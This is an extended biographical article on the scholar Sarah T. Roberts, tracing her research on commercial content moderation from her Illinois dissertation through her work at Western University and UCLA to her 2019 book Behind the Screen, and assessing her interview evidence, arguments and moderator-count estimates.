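# Sarah T. Roberts: career and work from Illinois doctoral research to UCLA

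## Doctoral research at Illinois and the study of hidden moderators, to 2014

Sarah T. Roberts is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who studies the internet, social media and the people who work behind them. She is best known for naming and documenting commercial content moderation, the organized, paid screening of what users post online. She began researching it in 2010 as a doctoral student at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, when few people outside the industry knew the job existed.

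### Education and earlier career

Roberts earned two degrees at the University of Wisconsin-Madison before she went to Illinois. UCLA's faculty profile, *Sarah T. Roberts*, lists a bachelor's degree in French and Spanish, with a certificate in women's studies, and a master's in library and information studies. She finished the bachelor's in 1997 and the master's in 2007. She also worked in computing alongside her studies, and the Oxford Internet Institute's profile, *Dr Sarah Roberts*, mentions 15 years as an information technology professional.

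As an undergraduate, Roberts worked in the largest computer lab on the Madison campus. In her doctoral dissertation, *Behind the Screen*, Roberts (2014) recalled a day there in the summer of 1994 when a colleague showed her Mosaic, an early graphical web browser. She told him that it would never take off because the internet was a medium for text. At the time, she spent her time online on bulletin board systems, text-only communities whose members kept order themselves, without pay and with a good deal of quarreling. That experience later shaped how she defined her subject.

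In 2009 she held a Google Policy Fellowship, which placed students in organizations concerned with technology policy. She spent it at the American Library Association's Washington offices and was the first participant from Wisconsin, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Roberts is 1st Badger in '09 Google Policy Fellowship* (2009). Her doctorate at Illinois was in library and information science, the study of how people organize, use and govern information. There she joined the Information in Society fellowship program, which trained future faculty in critical research on information.

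### From a newspaper report to a research subject

In the summer of 2010 Roberts read a *New York Times* report headlined "Concern for Those Who Screen the Web for Barbarity". It described Caleris, an outsourcing company in Iowa whose employees reviewed pictures and other material the public had uploaded to large websites. Caleris said it reviewed about 4.5 million images a day, according to The Bend Bulletin's reprint, *Policing Web content takes toll on screeners*. Workers at a similar firm, Telecommunications On Demand, earned $8 to $12 an hour. They viewed pages of 300 photographs and flagged those that were pornographic, violent, illegal in a certain country or against a client's rules. Some firms had begun to offer counseling to employees disturbed by the material.

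Roberts sent the article to friends, colleagues and professors, many of them scholars of digital media. A few had seen it, but none had heard of the job before. Once she thought about it, she found it obvious that the job had to exist, because no company would let strangers publish whatever they liked under its brand. She called the practice "commercial content moderation" (CCM), a term UCLA dates to 2010. The word "commercial" distinguishes moderation that companies organize and pay for from the work of volunteers, who had moderated online communities for years, including some on sites owned by businesses.

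In her dissertation, Roberts defines content moderation as the organized practice of screening user-generated content, meaning the text, images and video that people upload to sites they do not run. Screening can happen before an item appears, or after a user flags it or a company complains that someone has posted its property. In a 2017 interview with UCLA, she emphasized labor, describing professional activities that people "undertake for pay" to judge such material.

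Companies already automated part of the job with filters for banned words, tools that matched copyrighted files and programs that estimated how much bare skin a picture contained. But Roberts judged in 2014 that most material still needed a person who knew the site's rules, the relevant law, and the language and tastes of an audience that might live on another continent.

Roberts developed the idea into a research proposal in Cameron McCarthy's seminar on globalization, where she presented it alongside fellow students Safiya Noble and Ergin Bulut. McCarthy later sat on her dissertation committee with Lisa Nakamura of the University of Michigan and Greg Downey of Wisconsin; Linda C. Smith of Illinois chaired it. The Institute of Museum and Library Services, a federal agency, funded the doctorate. In June 2012 the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2012) announced that Roberts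 had also won the Garfield dissertation fellowship from Beta Phi Mu, an honor society for library and information students. The fellowship helped pay for the fieldwork.

### Four working arrangements

Moderators rarely share an employer or a job title, and Roberts began by sorting their workplaces into four types.

| Arrangement | Employer | Place | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | The platform itself, or a contracting firm that supplies it with staff | The platform company's own premises | Hourly or salaried; typically the best of the four |
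| Boutique firm | A specialist in moderation and brand management | The firm's offices, or workers' homes in any country | Varies, from permanent employment to payment per job |
| Call center | An outsourcing company with many clients and services | Large centers around the world, above all in the Philippines | Hourly and fairly low in the United States; varies elsewhere |
| Microlabor website | None in the usual sense; the worker accepts one task at a time | Anywhere with an internet connection | Per item, often a few cents or less |

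Suppose someone uploads a photograph of an injured animal. If an in-house team reviews it, a contractor at the platform's headquarters compares it with confidential company rules and presses a key to keep or remove it. The contractor is paid by the hour, and one whom Roberts interviewed made about three times what he had earned as a restaurant server. If the photograph appears on a snack brand's Facebook page, a moderator working from home for a boutique firm may check it against the brand's guidelines for about $10 an hour. At an American outsourcing company of the kind in the *Times* report, a screener earning $8 to $12 an hour might see it as one of 300 pictures on a page, with no information about who posted it.

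On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each photograph is a separate job. Roberts kept a screenshot from October 2011 of an offer to judge possibly offensive images for one cent each. At that rate, a worker would have to judge 800 images an hour, or one every four and a half seconds, to earn the $8 at the bottom of the *Times* range. The worker is not guaranteed more tasks, benefits or colleagues to talk to. These figures come from different firms and years, so they give only a rough idea of the pay gaps between the arrangements.

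Companies also combine the four. In 2012 the journalist Adrian Chen reported in *Gawker* that Facebook used workers on oDesk, another microlabor site, alongside its own staff. Some of the oDesk workers had given him their training documents.

For call centers, Roberts relied heavily on the companies' own advertising. She analyzed their websites with two methods of discourse analysis, which examine how words and pictures together draw on what an audience already believes. The Caleris home page showed a red barn and cornfields above the slogan "Outsource to Iowa — not India". Roberts pointed out that the company called its work outsourcing even though the work stayed in the United States, and that it named India, not a neighboring state, as the competition. MicroSourcing, in the Philippines, advertised its employees' command of English and of Western slang, and sold dedicated offshore teams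 under the name "Virtual Captives". She concluded that these firms were selling their workers' cultural knowledge, and she interpreted the Philippine case in light of the country's history as an American colony. Roberts still needed to talk to moderators, because advertising is good evidence of what a firm thinks its customers want but much weaker evidence of what happens in the workplace.

### Finding people to interview

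Roberts found moderators hard to reach. From mid-2010 she ran Google searches every quarter for companies that offered moderation and tracked them as they appeared and vanished. She put up flyers in the Iowa communities where she hoped to reach Caleris employees and spoke to the public librarians there. Nobody volunteered. She thought employers might have warned their staff after the press coverage not to talk to outsiders.

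In June 2012, Roberts found a moderator and an executive from a digital news company through her contacts on the East Coast. Then someone realized that an acquaintance's job was content moderation, which led Roberts to three current and former contractors at a large social media company in Silicon Valley. By sending cold emails to the firms on her list, she reached the chief operations officer of a Canadian boutique firm and one of its moderators, who lived in Scotland. Her interview with that moderator, in January 2013, was the last of the seven.

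Several participants broke non-disclosure agreements by speaking to Roberts and could have lost their jobs, so she gave every person and company a pseudonym. She worked from a list of 13 open questions but let the conversation go beyond them. She did not ask anyone to describe the worst thing they had seen, partly because reporters already did so and partly because the question might cause further harm, but the subject usually came up anyway. She then coded the transcripts for recurring themes, following grounded theory, in which the researcher builds an explanation from the data instead of testing one chosen beforehand.

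### MegaTech: contractors in Silicon Valley

The fullest account concerns "MegaTech", whose users upload video. When Roberts interviewed them, Max Breen had left its moderation team a year earlier, Josh Santos was in his last week and Caitlyn Brooks had been there for three months. All were recent graduates with little experience of the technology industry, glad of work in a poor job market. Outside contracting firms employed them for one year at an hourly wage. After a compulsory three-month break they could return for a second and final year. They worked on MegaTech's campus but could not use the climbing wall in the lobby, because the company's insurance did not cover them. Roberts writes that they had no health benefits, although Brooks mentioned a medical plan that she thought paid for one session with a psychiatrist.

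When a user flagged a video, automatic filters handled it first. The remaining videos went into a queue, and moderators drew from it in batches of ten. Each video appeared as a sheet of 30 or 40 stills, so a moderator could often decide in seconds without playing it. Breen estimated that he handled 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day, or one every 14 to 19 seconds over eight hours. Santos called the work "factory work, almost". By the time Santos worked there, the company had sent pornography and spam, which he estimated at 60 to 70 percent of the volume, to a team in India. This hurt the on-site team's figures, because the company had rated them on the number of videos they reviewed.

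A group of full-time employees wrote the rules. The contractors could comment on them at weekly meetings, but Santos thought their opinion changed nothing. His main example was war footage. MegaTech kept graphic videos from Syria online, behind an age limit, so that people there could show the world what was happening, but took down similar videos from Mexico's drug war because the policy staff did not consider them newsworthy. Brooks described the same difference but did not know the reason. Santos blamed the personal interests of one policy employee. Roberts thought such decisions served an unacknowledged foreign policy function and might tacitly support the position of the United States. The two workers' agreement makes the double standard fairly credible, but the reason for it is less certain because Roberts interviewed nobody from the policy group.

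All three told Roberts that they coped well, but they also said things that suggested otherwise. Breen had gained weight and drunk more, and called the effect of the job "permanently damaging". Brooks sometimes had to stop and talk to a teammate. Santos could look at stills of violence but found the sound of screaming or crying hard to bear, though he also said that it had been one of the least stressful years of his life. None of them wanted to burden friends with what they had seen. A counselor visited occasionally, but Brooks left the group session more stressed than when she arrived, and Breen used his exit interview to urge that counseling be mandatory. Roberts took the contradictions as a sign of harm that the workers could not easily admit, since being able to handle the material was the job's main qualification. That is plausible, though it leaves workers few ways to be believed when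 the job really has done them little damage.

He took some pride in a faster procedure for alerting the authorities to suicide threats. By his account it had helped prevent nine suicides, out of about 800 videos. He also wondered aloud whether MegaTech, with its abusive comments, had driven some of those people to despair.

### OnlineExperts and YouNews

"OnlineExperts", the Canadian boutique firm, had about 260 workers and no office. Rick Roth, the executive whom Roberts quotes, had started there as a moderator in 2008. The firm first hired students to moderate comments on news sites, but found that they lacked the historical background and turned to people over 40. It went back to younger staff when Facebook pages became its main business. It moderated in about twenty languages and advertised that it used people and no filters. One snack company called in the firm after a post in support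 of gay rights drew more than 20,000 comments in four hours, many of them hostile.

Roth regarded all this as brand protection and had no patience with users who complained of censorship. "There really is no free speech on commercial sites," he told Roberts. Moderators had to apply the client's values instead of their own, and some left because they could not, or because the comments kept them awake. Roth managed his employees at a distance, so his evidence about their distress is second-hand. Roberts adds that the firm's staff posed as ordinary customers to steer discussions, but the passages she quotes from Roth describe only posting on behalf of the brand.

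Melinda Green, the moderator from the news company, did describe such disguises. She had to invent identities and recommend the site's articles to its own users. (The chapter on method names this company "Diginews" and the later chapter "YouNews"; they appear to be the same.) Green had worked from home in 2007 and 2008, nominally 40 hours a week, removing abusive comments from discussion pages. Filters caught the most common slurs, but users invented spellings to get round them. She could delete a comment but had no official identity to reply under, and when she did identify herself as the moderator, users threatened her with rape. She cried often, checked the site outside her paid hours and came to trust strangers less. "I used to call myself a sin eater," she said, using an old name for someone who takes on the sins of others. She felt that she absorbed the hatred without reducing it, because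 the people who wrote it would post it elsewhere.

Green is also important to Roberts's definition because she had moderated as a volunteer, in a forum about racism whose members had agreed to strict rules. There she could warn people, send them something to read and rewrite the guidelines with her fellow moderators, and the members helped to keep order. The material could be just as contentious as in her paid job. But in the paid job she lacked that authority over the site, and with it any sense that the users had a stake in keeping it civil. She advised companies not to have a comment section unless they had a very good reason for one. One person's comparison of two quite different sites cannot show that payment made the difference, but it suggests that "commercial" in Roberts's definition can mean more than being paid.

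### The reach of seven interviews

Roberts followed the methodologist Irving Seidman, who holds that interviews are valuable for their depth and for the connections they reveal among people in different circumstances. She did not present her participants as a representative sample. The study does well by Seidman's standard. Three unrelated companies hired people to protect a brand, and moderators at each had to set aside their own convictions and were still affected by the work at home in some way. This shared pattern is harder to dismiss than complaints from a single team. The three MegaTech interviews are less independent of one another, since the interviewees held the same job and Breen had recommended Santos for it.

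Not all seven participants had direct experience, since one was an executive who had managed moderation at the news company. The findings chapters quote only five of the seven. The study had no comparison group or follow-up, so the interviews cannot show how many moderators suffer harm, how badly or for how long. Roberts called for research that would follow workers over the years.

A larger gap is that Roberts interviewed nobody from call centers or microlabor websites, which make up the bottom half of her table. All seven participants came from Western countries and spoke English. Most of them thought poorly of moderation done in India or the Philippines, but she interviewed no one there who could respond. Her account of the cheapest labor therefore relies on advertisements, journalism and other scholars' research, including a 2010 study which found that many people on Mechanical Turk made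 $2 an hour or less. Roberts acknowledged this and named the Philippines as her next destination. Western University in Ontario had already hired her by the time she finished in April 2014, and a book that grew out of the research followed in 2019.

Roberts claimed that hers was the first empirical evidence from such workers in any academic study, "to my knowledge". Journalists had published such evidence earlier, the *Times* in 2010 and Chen in 2012, so the claim depends on the word "academic". The related research she cites does not contradict it, since it deals with volunteer moderators, call center staff, airport screeners and Mechanical Turk workers in general. But her chapter on method describes no systematic search for earlier studies, and her definition of these workers is broad. It includes people paid to moderate comments on news sites, as Green was, and Roth recalled that newspapers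 had done that work themselves before his firm took it on. An earlier academic study based on interviews with newsroom staff who screened readers' comments would therefore disprove the general claim. The claim is more secure for contractors at a large social media platform, the group she learned most about.

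## Posts at Western University and UCLA, 2013 to 2018

### Western University and the *Wired* report

In 2013, before finishing her dissertation, Roberts moved to London, Ontario, where Western University had hired her as an assistant professor of information and media studies. According to *Professor uncovers the internet's hidden labour force*, a 2014 profile from Western University, she had discussed moderation on National Public Radio's *All Things Considered* the year before. She had also just given a talk at UCLA, which hired her two years later.

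In October 2014 Adrian Chen, the journalist who had written about Facebook's oDesk workers, brought the subject to a much larger audience with a report in *Wired*. This time he went to the Philippines and talked to moderators there, which Roberts had not done for her dissertation, and he quoted her in the report. In *The Internet's Invisible Sin-Eaters*, a conversation from the same month, he also asked her how she had become interested in moderation. The title recalls the name that Melinda Green, one of Roberts's interviewees, had given herself.

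In a passage that Carrigan (2016) reproduced in *Moderating social media and the challenge of normativity*, Chen included an estimate by Hemanshu Nigam, a former chief security officer of MySpace, that there were "well over 100,000" moderators worldwide. That was about twice Google's total staff and nearly 14 times Facebook's. It was one consultant's estimate, and it covered mobile apps and cloud storage as well as social media. Chen wrote that the work was moving to the Philippines because wages there were a fraction of American ones and because, according to moderation companies, the country's ties to the United States, its former colonial ruler, helped Filipinos judge what Americans would find offensive.

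### Race, gender and profit in "Dirty Work"

In the book chapter *Commercial Content Moderation: Digital Laborers' Dirty Work*, Roberts (2016) asked why racist and sexist material survives on sites that claim to forbid it. Part of her answer is that many sites let users publish first and have moderators look at an item only after somebody flags it, so it can gather viewers before any employee sees it.

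Roberts also argued that when a moderator reviews a racist video and leaves it up, users can't see that the company has made a choice, because good moderation leaves no trace. They therefore take such material for a natural reflection of the culture, when people applying company rules have let it stay. She added that companies write those rules with conflicting commercial aims, since shocking material attracts an audience the site can offer advertisers but can also damage the brand.

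Her main example comes from MegaTech, the Silicon Valley company in her dissertation. Max Breen told her that its confidential rules did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. He objected at weekly meetings with the four- or five-person policy group and said he had "probably ten meltdowns" about it. The group always heard him out but never changed the rule. Roberts concluded that MegaTech would rather allow too much racist material than too little, because a reputation for strictness would drive users away. Breen's account is good evidence that the company chose its policy knowingly but weaker evidence of its motive, since he reported no reason from the policy group and a sincere commitment to free expression could have led to the same rule. Roberts accepted that such principles might play a part but held that on a commercial site the profit motive always counterbalances them.

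Roberts used "Bed Intruder", a YouTube hit of 2010, to show that mockery could be profitable. A local television station in Alabama had interviewed Antoine Dodson, a young Black man, after an intruder tried to rape his sister. The Gregory Brothers, a group of white musicians, set the interview to music and drew millions of views. Other people then uploaded pictures of themselves dressed as Dodson, some in blackface. Roberts placed the episode in the tradition of minstrel shows, in which white performers blackened their faces to ridicule Black people, and noted that the attack on a woman was no longer part of the joke. She also cited an opposing view from the media scholar Amber Johnson, who had pointed out that Dodson marketed himself shrewdly and looked after his family, which challenged stereotypes about poor and uneducated people. Roberts found this compelling but thought the blackface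 costumes showed that many viewers had missed it.

Exceptions to the rules could also help a victim. In 2004 Hillary Adams, a teenager in Texas, secretly filmed her father, a family court judge, beating her. Years later she posted the video on YouTube, where it drew more than two million views in two days. It seemed to break the site's rules against shocking material and violence against children, but it stayed up after it became popular. Roberts inferred that Adams "must have had someone" among the moderators on her side. Later in the chapter she allowed that moderators might have missed such videos. That reading is safer because she had no evidence from anyone at YouTube. She also noticed advertisements before several of the disturbing videos she discussed, so the company could earn money from evidence of abuse as well as from ridicule.

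In her dissertation, Roberts had mostly asked how companies organize moderation and how it affects moderators, but in this chapter she asked how it affects everyone else's view of the world. Her evidence from inside the companies still came from the MegaTech interviews, so the new contribution was her argument about race and popular entertainment.

### Canadian garbage in Manila

The same year, in *Digital Refuse*, Roberts (2016) compared moderation with the export of waste. She began with 50 shipping containers that a Canadian company had sent from Vancouver to Manila. The company had declared the contents recyclable, but they included household garbage and used adult diapers. The containers sat in the port for more than two years. The company's owner refused to take them back, and the Canadian government said it had neither the jurisdiction nor the money to retrieve them. The Basel Convention,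 a 1989 international treaty, was supposed to prevent rich countries from disposing of hazardous waste this way. By the time Roberts wrote, 29 of the containers had ended up in dumps in the Philippines.

Roberts saw the same relationship in moderation. Companies in North America and Europe send unpleasant work to places where labor is cheaper, and their users never see who does it. Layers of contractors also protect the companies. If a moderator in Manila finds the material unbearable, he cannot easily complain to Facebook or Google, because neither employs him. Roberts compared this to the distance between Apple and the workers at Foxconn, its manufacturer, and called the benefit to the companies "plausible deniability".

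She also described a physical link between the two trades. People need phones and computers to make videos and to moderate them. These machines soon become obsolete, and many are shipped to poorer countries, where workers take them apart using crude, dangerous methods. Some of this work happens near Manila, in the same urban area as the moderators' offices. Roberts had already connected Philippine outsourcing with American colonial rule in her dissertation. She now extended the argument from labor to equipment and the waste trade.

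Roberts acknowledged that the comparison had limits, since moderators do not face the physical dangers of people who break up old electronics. She also wrote that it was not enough to call all moderation exploitation, because an outsourcing job in the Philippines could, at its best, be a good professional job with relatively high pay and an air-conditioned office. But nobody had studied what years of looking at horrifying material did to a person, and she thought it wrong to dismiss the danger just because it was unlikely to be physical.

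The comparison is more convincing as an account of labor than of the waste itself. The containers came from Canada and stayed in Manila, whereas a video that a moderator in Manila deletes may have come from anywhere, including the Philippines, and leaves nothing physical behind. The harm to the moderator could remain there, but Roberts lacked evidence of it. The worker she quoted, who called the internet's unscreened content "a cesspool", was one of her dissertation interviewees, all of whom were in Western countries.

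### UCLA and wider public attention

Roberts moved to UCLA's Department of Information Studies as an assistant professor in 2016. After that year's presidential election, commentators discussing how social media had influenced voters focused mainly on algorithms. In *Social Media's Silent Filter*, Roberts responded that algorithms were only part of the explanation, because people also decided what stayed online.

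Facebook soon provided strong support for this. On May 3, 2017, near the end of Roberts's first academic year in Los Angeles, the company announced that it would add 3,000 screeners to its existing 4,500, for a total of 7,500, UCLA's *Who watches out for the watchers* reported. Unlike Nigam's estimate, these figures came from a company describing its own operation. The announcement also fitted Roberts's judgment in 2014 that software could not do most of the work, since one of the world's richest technology companies was still hiring thousands of people to do it.

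Moderators were also beginning to speak publicly. Roberts appeared on a radio program with Rochelle LaPlante, who moderated images as an independent contractor in Los Angeles. LaPlante spoke under her own name, a considerable change from Roberts's own interviewees, who had all been anonymous. According to Science Friday's *The Invisible Humans Who Sanitize the Internet*, LaPlante was poorly paid and often had to choose between graphic material and no work. Two former moderators were meanwhile suing Microsoft, saying the job had given them post-traumatic stress disorder. Microsoft replied that it gave its moderators tools to reduce the emotional harm and required them to attend counseling.

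In December 2017 Roberts held a symposium on content moderation at UCLA. An article from that month, which Shannon (2017) reposted, credited her with tracing how moderation went from volunteers' work for communities they cared about to a corporate practice. UCLA's Luskin Center, which supports research on history and policy, funded her in 2017–18 to extend that history by looking for the precursors of commercial moderation, both online and offline.

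### Secrecy and revenue in "Digital Detritus"

Roberts's next essay, "Digital detritus: 'Error' and the logic of opacity in social media content moderation", appeared in March 2018 in a special issue of the online journal *First Monday* (volume 23, number 3) on feminist perspectives on digital labor. "Detritus" refers to the material that platforms remove.

Roberts had reported in "Digital Refuse" that companies said they kept their detailed rules secret because users would find ways around them and competitors might learn from them. Breen had also given her the first reason. Roberts was not satisfied with this explanation. As GenderIT, a website on gender and technology, summarizes her work, platforms moderate through "a complex web of nebulous rules and procedural opacity". She pointed out that social media were "already highly regulated", although seldom in a way that pleased everyone.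 In a passage that the education writer Downes quotes, she argues that platforms ultimately reduce every moderation decision to "the key criterion" of an item's value as a possible source of revenue. On this account, secrecy hides the commercial basis of these decisions. Roberts thought that the resulting sites offered little political challenge and might even strengthen those who already held power.

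A dispute from September 2016 shows how hard it is for outsiders to understand such decisions. A Norwegian author posted Nick Ut's Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph of Kim Phuc, a girl running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam, and Facebook deleted it. Fortune (2016) treated the deletion as a conflict between Facebook's roles as a place for family pictures and a source of news. The photograph clearly broke a restriction on nudity, but it was also one of the best-known images of the war. Users who saw only that it was gone could not tell whether a person or a program had removed it, or whether anyone had considered its history.

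The case also shows that Roberts's main claim is hard to test. A company might delete the photograph to reassure advertisers or keep it to avoid angering users, and either decision would count as commercial. Her earlier work suggests a more modest version of the claim. In "Dirty Work" she had described company policies as a balance between users, advertisers, shareholders, local norms and the law. One of her MegaTech interviewees had blamed the uneven rules on war footage on a single policy employee's interests, which have no obvious connection with revenue. Revenue probably limits what a platform will tolerate, but it is much less likely to decide every case.

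Soon afterwards, on April 24, 2018, Facebook published the internal guidelines its moderators used. Until then outsiders had depended on leaks, including the documents that *Gawker* obtained in 2012 and *The Guardian* in 2017. The company evidently decided it could operate with its rules public, which weakens the argument that they had to be secret to work. But Facebook still did not tell users who had applied the rules to a given post, or why, so the procedural part of Roberts's complaint stood.

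### "The Cleaners" and the honors of 2018

Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck's documentary *The Cleaners* (2018) is about moderators in the Philippines. Roberts advised the filmmakers and appears in the film, which screened at the Sundance festival and aired that November on the American public broadcaster PBS. At one point the film compares digital moderation to physical dumping sites, as Roberts had done two years earlier, though the resemblance alone does not prove that the filmmakers took the comparison from her.

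Roberts also wrote about the film in *Meet the people who scar themselves to clean up our social media*, an article for the Canadian magazine *Maclean's*, which disclosed that she was the film's academic adviser. The magazine introduced moderation as hard, low-paying work. Roberts had written in "Digital Refuse" that the best outsourcing jobs in the Philippines paid relatively well. Both descriptions can be true, because a good wage in Manila may still be a fraction of what an American would earn.

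On April 25, 2018, the day after Facebook published its guidelines, the Carnegie Corporation of New York named Roberts an Andrew Carnegie Fellow. The fellowship came with $200,000, and she was one of 31 fellows chosen from about 270 applicants, according to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences. Keni (2018), in *UCLA professor named Carnegie Fellow for research on content moderation*, reported that the money was for her research on commercial content moderation. The funded project's title began "Behind the Screen: Digitally Laboring", and her dissertation and the book she was preparing had the same main title.

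UCLA's announcement said the fellowship program supports scholars who bring fresh perspectives from the humanities and social sciences to pressing issues. The Carnegie Corporation called Roberts "a leading authority" on commercial content moderation in its profile of her. Her dean at UCLA, Marcelo Suárez-Orozco, praised her originality and the urgency of her research.

Roberts also won the 2018 Pioneer Award of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American organization that defends civil liberties online. UCLA, which calls it the Barlow Pioneer Award, says the foundation gave it to her for her work on commercial content moderation. The Tech Humanist (2020), a podcast on which she was a guest, also described it as an award for "groundbreaking research" on the subject.

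## The book "Behind the Screen" and its reception, 2019 to 2022

Yale University Press published *Behind the Screen: Content Moderation in the Shadows of Social Media* on June 25, 2019, according to the advance-copy service NetGalley. Roberts kept her dissertation's main title and much of its material, and added interviews with moderators in Manila, where she had planned in 2014 to go next. She told UCLA that she wanted to give a voice to workers whom non-disclosure agreements had silenced. She also hoped to reach regulators, people in Silicon Valley and readers with no academic training.

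### The argument, chapter by chapter

The first chapter recounts how the public learned about commercial content moderation and how Roberts came to study it. The second sets out her four working arrangements and uses them to dispute the expectation, held by the sociologist Manuel Castells and others, that the information age would bring more flexible jobs, higher status and more leisure. Roberts found low wages and low status instead, as Akgul (2019) explained in *Book Review* for the *LSE Review of Books*. Drawing on the geographer David Harvey, she argues that the changes in work were "of benefit almost solely to employers and corporate interests". At MegaTech, for example, one-year contracts gave the company flexibility and left the contractors looking for work.

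The third chapter returns to MegaTech and examines where its rules came from. In *Book review*, in *New Media & Society*, Gerrard (2020) singles out Roberts's description of Silicon Valley as "educated, economically elite, politically libertarian, and racially monochromatic". People from this narrow setting write rules that moderators elsewhere must apply to users worldwide.

The fourth chapter covers the Canadian boutique firm and the news site from the dissertation. Rick, the firm's executive, explains that one client might favor gun control and another the National Rifle Association, so a moderator had to change standards with each client. Melinda Green, whom Akgul calls Melinda Graham, recalls managers telling her that they did not want users to think the site was censoring them, which helps explain why she had much less authority there than on her volunteer forum. The fifth chapter is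 about Manila. In the last chapter, Roberts explains why companies will probably always need human moderators and raises questions about the future of the work.

### Moderating in Manila

Roberts interviewed five moderators in Eastwood City, a business district of Metro Manila. According to Jacobin's *The Internet’s Invisible Cleanup Crew*, they met in a coffee shop near a monument to workers in business process outsourcing, the industry that does other companies' routine work. The monument shows a man and two women with headsets and briefcases. Roberts called the chapter "Modern heroes", though outsourcing workers took moderation jobs when they could not get more competitive call-center positions.

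The five worked on profiles for a dating app with millions of users. One of them, Drake Pineda, said the quota was about 150 "tickets", or cases, an hour, and a colleague remembered when it had been 100. The increase cut the average time per case from 36 seconds to 24. Their team had meanwhile shrunk from 105 people to 24, and the workers partly blamed cheaper competition from India for the higher quota. If everyone worked at once and met the quota, the team's output would have fallen from 10,500 tickets an hour to 3,600, so the firm had apparently lost most of this work as well as speeding up the rest.

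In a talk on the book at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, Roberts described a sharper change. Moderators in the Philippines told her they used to have about 30 seconds for each item and now had 10 to 12. That comes to at least 300 items an hour, twice Pineda's quota, so she may have been describing another team, or tickets that contained several items. She pointed out that workers who must review twice as much for the same wage in effect take a 50 percent pay cut per item.

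The best guide to the wage is Adrian Chen's earlier reporting from the Philippines. Outsourcing firms there paid moderators as little as $300 a month, according to Marketplace's *Invisible labor keeps Facebook clean* (2014). That is less than $2 an hour for a 40-hour week. Chen met different workers almost five years before the book appeared, so his figure gives only a rough idea of what Roberts's interviewees earned.

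Roberts places these jobs in the history of the Philippine call-center industry. The country had recently overtaken India as the world's call-center capital, despite having only a tenth of India's population. Special economic zones offered foreign companies tax exemptions, reliable electricity and enough bandwidth to move large amounts of data. Roberts sees these advantages as a legacy of American colonial rule, with its "military, economic and cultural dominance". She told her audience that firms advertised their workers' colloquial American English "as if that just happened by happenstance". But this history did not give moderators in Manila an American's knowledge of American life, and the book describes how hard it is to judge material from outside one's preferred language and everyday culture.

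The shrinking team complicates this explanation. India was never an American colony, yet the workers saw it as the competitor undercutting them. The colonial connection helps explain why Manila could compete for the work, but price seems to better explain why the work did not stay.

The chapter addresses a serious weakness of the dissertation, which had no interviews with call center workers, though five people from one district can't represent a national industry. Gerrard and Akgul both list rural Iowa, India and Mexico among the places where Roberts's interviewees worked, but they quote moderators only from Manila and the companies already in the dissertation, and neither quotes anyone from a microlabor website.

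### How secrecy serves the platforms

In "Digital Detritus" Roberts had written mainly about secret rules. The book is also about the secrecy of the job, which she thinks protects companies in several ways. Platforms presented themselves as a direct route from the user to the world, as in YouTube's slogan "Broadcast Yourself". Roberts told her audience that nobody expects a television studio to let passers-by say whatever they like on air, because everyone knows the studio chooses what to broadcast. Social media companies made such choices too, but users who did not know about the moderators had less reason to hold the companies responsible for those choices.

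Secrecy also separates the workers from one another. One may be called a community manager while another prepares data for machine learning, and neither may realize that they are both moderating. Non-disclosure agreements make it harder for them to find out. Using contractors and short terms of employment also gives companies "plausible deniability", a phrase Roberts had already used about outsourcing. In the book she applies it to injuries that take time to appear, since a moderator who falls ill after the contract ends is no longer on the company's premises or payroll.

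These arrangements clearly benefit the companies, but that does not prove they were designed to. Roberts said that the companies had always treated moderation as an afterthought and a cost, and neglect could produce much of the same invisibility. The non-disclosure agreements are better evidence of intent, because Roberts found that the companies took them especially seriously for moderators, although she acknowledged that Silicon Valley firms ask almost everyone to sign one.

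Because Roberts kept MegaTech's real name confidential, about six companies told her they were certain she had written about them. This suggests that the working conditions she described were common, though it does not confirm the details of her account.

### Remedies for moderators

When someone at the Council on Foreign Relations asked how to improve moderation, Roberts said workers had told her they wanted more pay, which she took as a request for companies to value the work more. In May 2019 Facebook had announced a minimum of $15 an hour for contract moderators in the United States, with higher rates in expensive cities. Roberts welcomed this, but noted that it did not cover the many moderators abroad and that most other companies had not done the same.

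She also called for better benefits and less secrecy, because she thought secrecy made the psychological strain worse. Counseling at work was often voluntary, so moderators who wanted it had to leave the queue and walk past the boss, and everyone could see that they were struggling. Some workers, like Max Breen, therefore wanted it to be mandatory. In 2020 Roberts told UCLA that moderators found it hard to trust a counselor whom their employer paid, and that in some cases information had leaked back to the company. Compulsory sessions would remove the stigma of attending but would not stop the leaks, so the counselor would also need to be independent.

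Other changes would be simple. Moderators could see images blurred or in black and white until they needed a closer look. Some already squinted to judge how much blood there was without taking in the rest. Moderators could also mute videos, which would help those who could bear the pictures but not the screaming. Roberts also suggested letting workers avoid a category such as child abuse on days when they could not face it, though other moderators would then have to review that material unless the company also reduced the total.

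For that reason, her most ambitious idea was to reduce how much people upload. She cited a computer scientist who had developed a tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse. He said that nobody in the boardrooms he visited ever proposed slowing the flow of new posts. Platforms depend on that flow to bring users back and sell advertising, so reducing it would cost them far more than a blurred screen. It would also help moderators more, because there would be less disturbing material to review.

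### How many moderators are there?

Yale advertised the book by stating that "more than 100,000" commercial content moderators worked on mainstream social media platforms. The description, which appears on the Portobello Bookshop's website, gives no source for the number. The most likely source is Hemanshu Nigam's estimate in Chen's *Wired* report. Roberts had advised Chen on the report, and on the day it came out she quoted the estimate in *WIRED publishes piece on commercial content moderation (CCM) in Philippines* (2014), a post on her website, Illusion of Volition. If Yale did use Nigam's estimate, it was almost five years old and had not been limited to social media.

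Roberts reached a similar total by a different method. At the Council on Foreign Relations, she estimated "maybe 100,000" and said this might be conservative. She started from the workforce figures that Google and Facebook had published, which were in the tens of thousands, and reasoned that many other companies needed moderators too. This makes 100,000 a plausible order of magnitude, but the number to add for the other companies is a guess.

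Other writers gave different numbers of moderators. The Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2019) put the worldwide total at an estimated 150,000, while Jacobin wrote of "tens of thousands". Yvette Wohn, a researcher at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told NJIT that nobody knows how many moderators exist, but that there are at least tens of thousands. Her minimum is compatible with Yale's figure and describes the evidence more accurately. She also said that volunteers greatly outnumber professionals, so any estimate has to make clear which group it covers.

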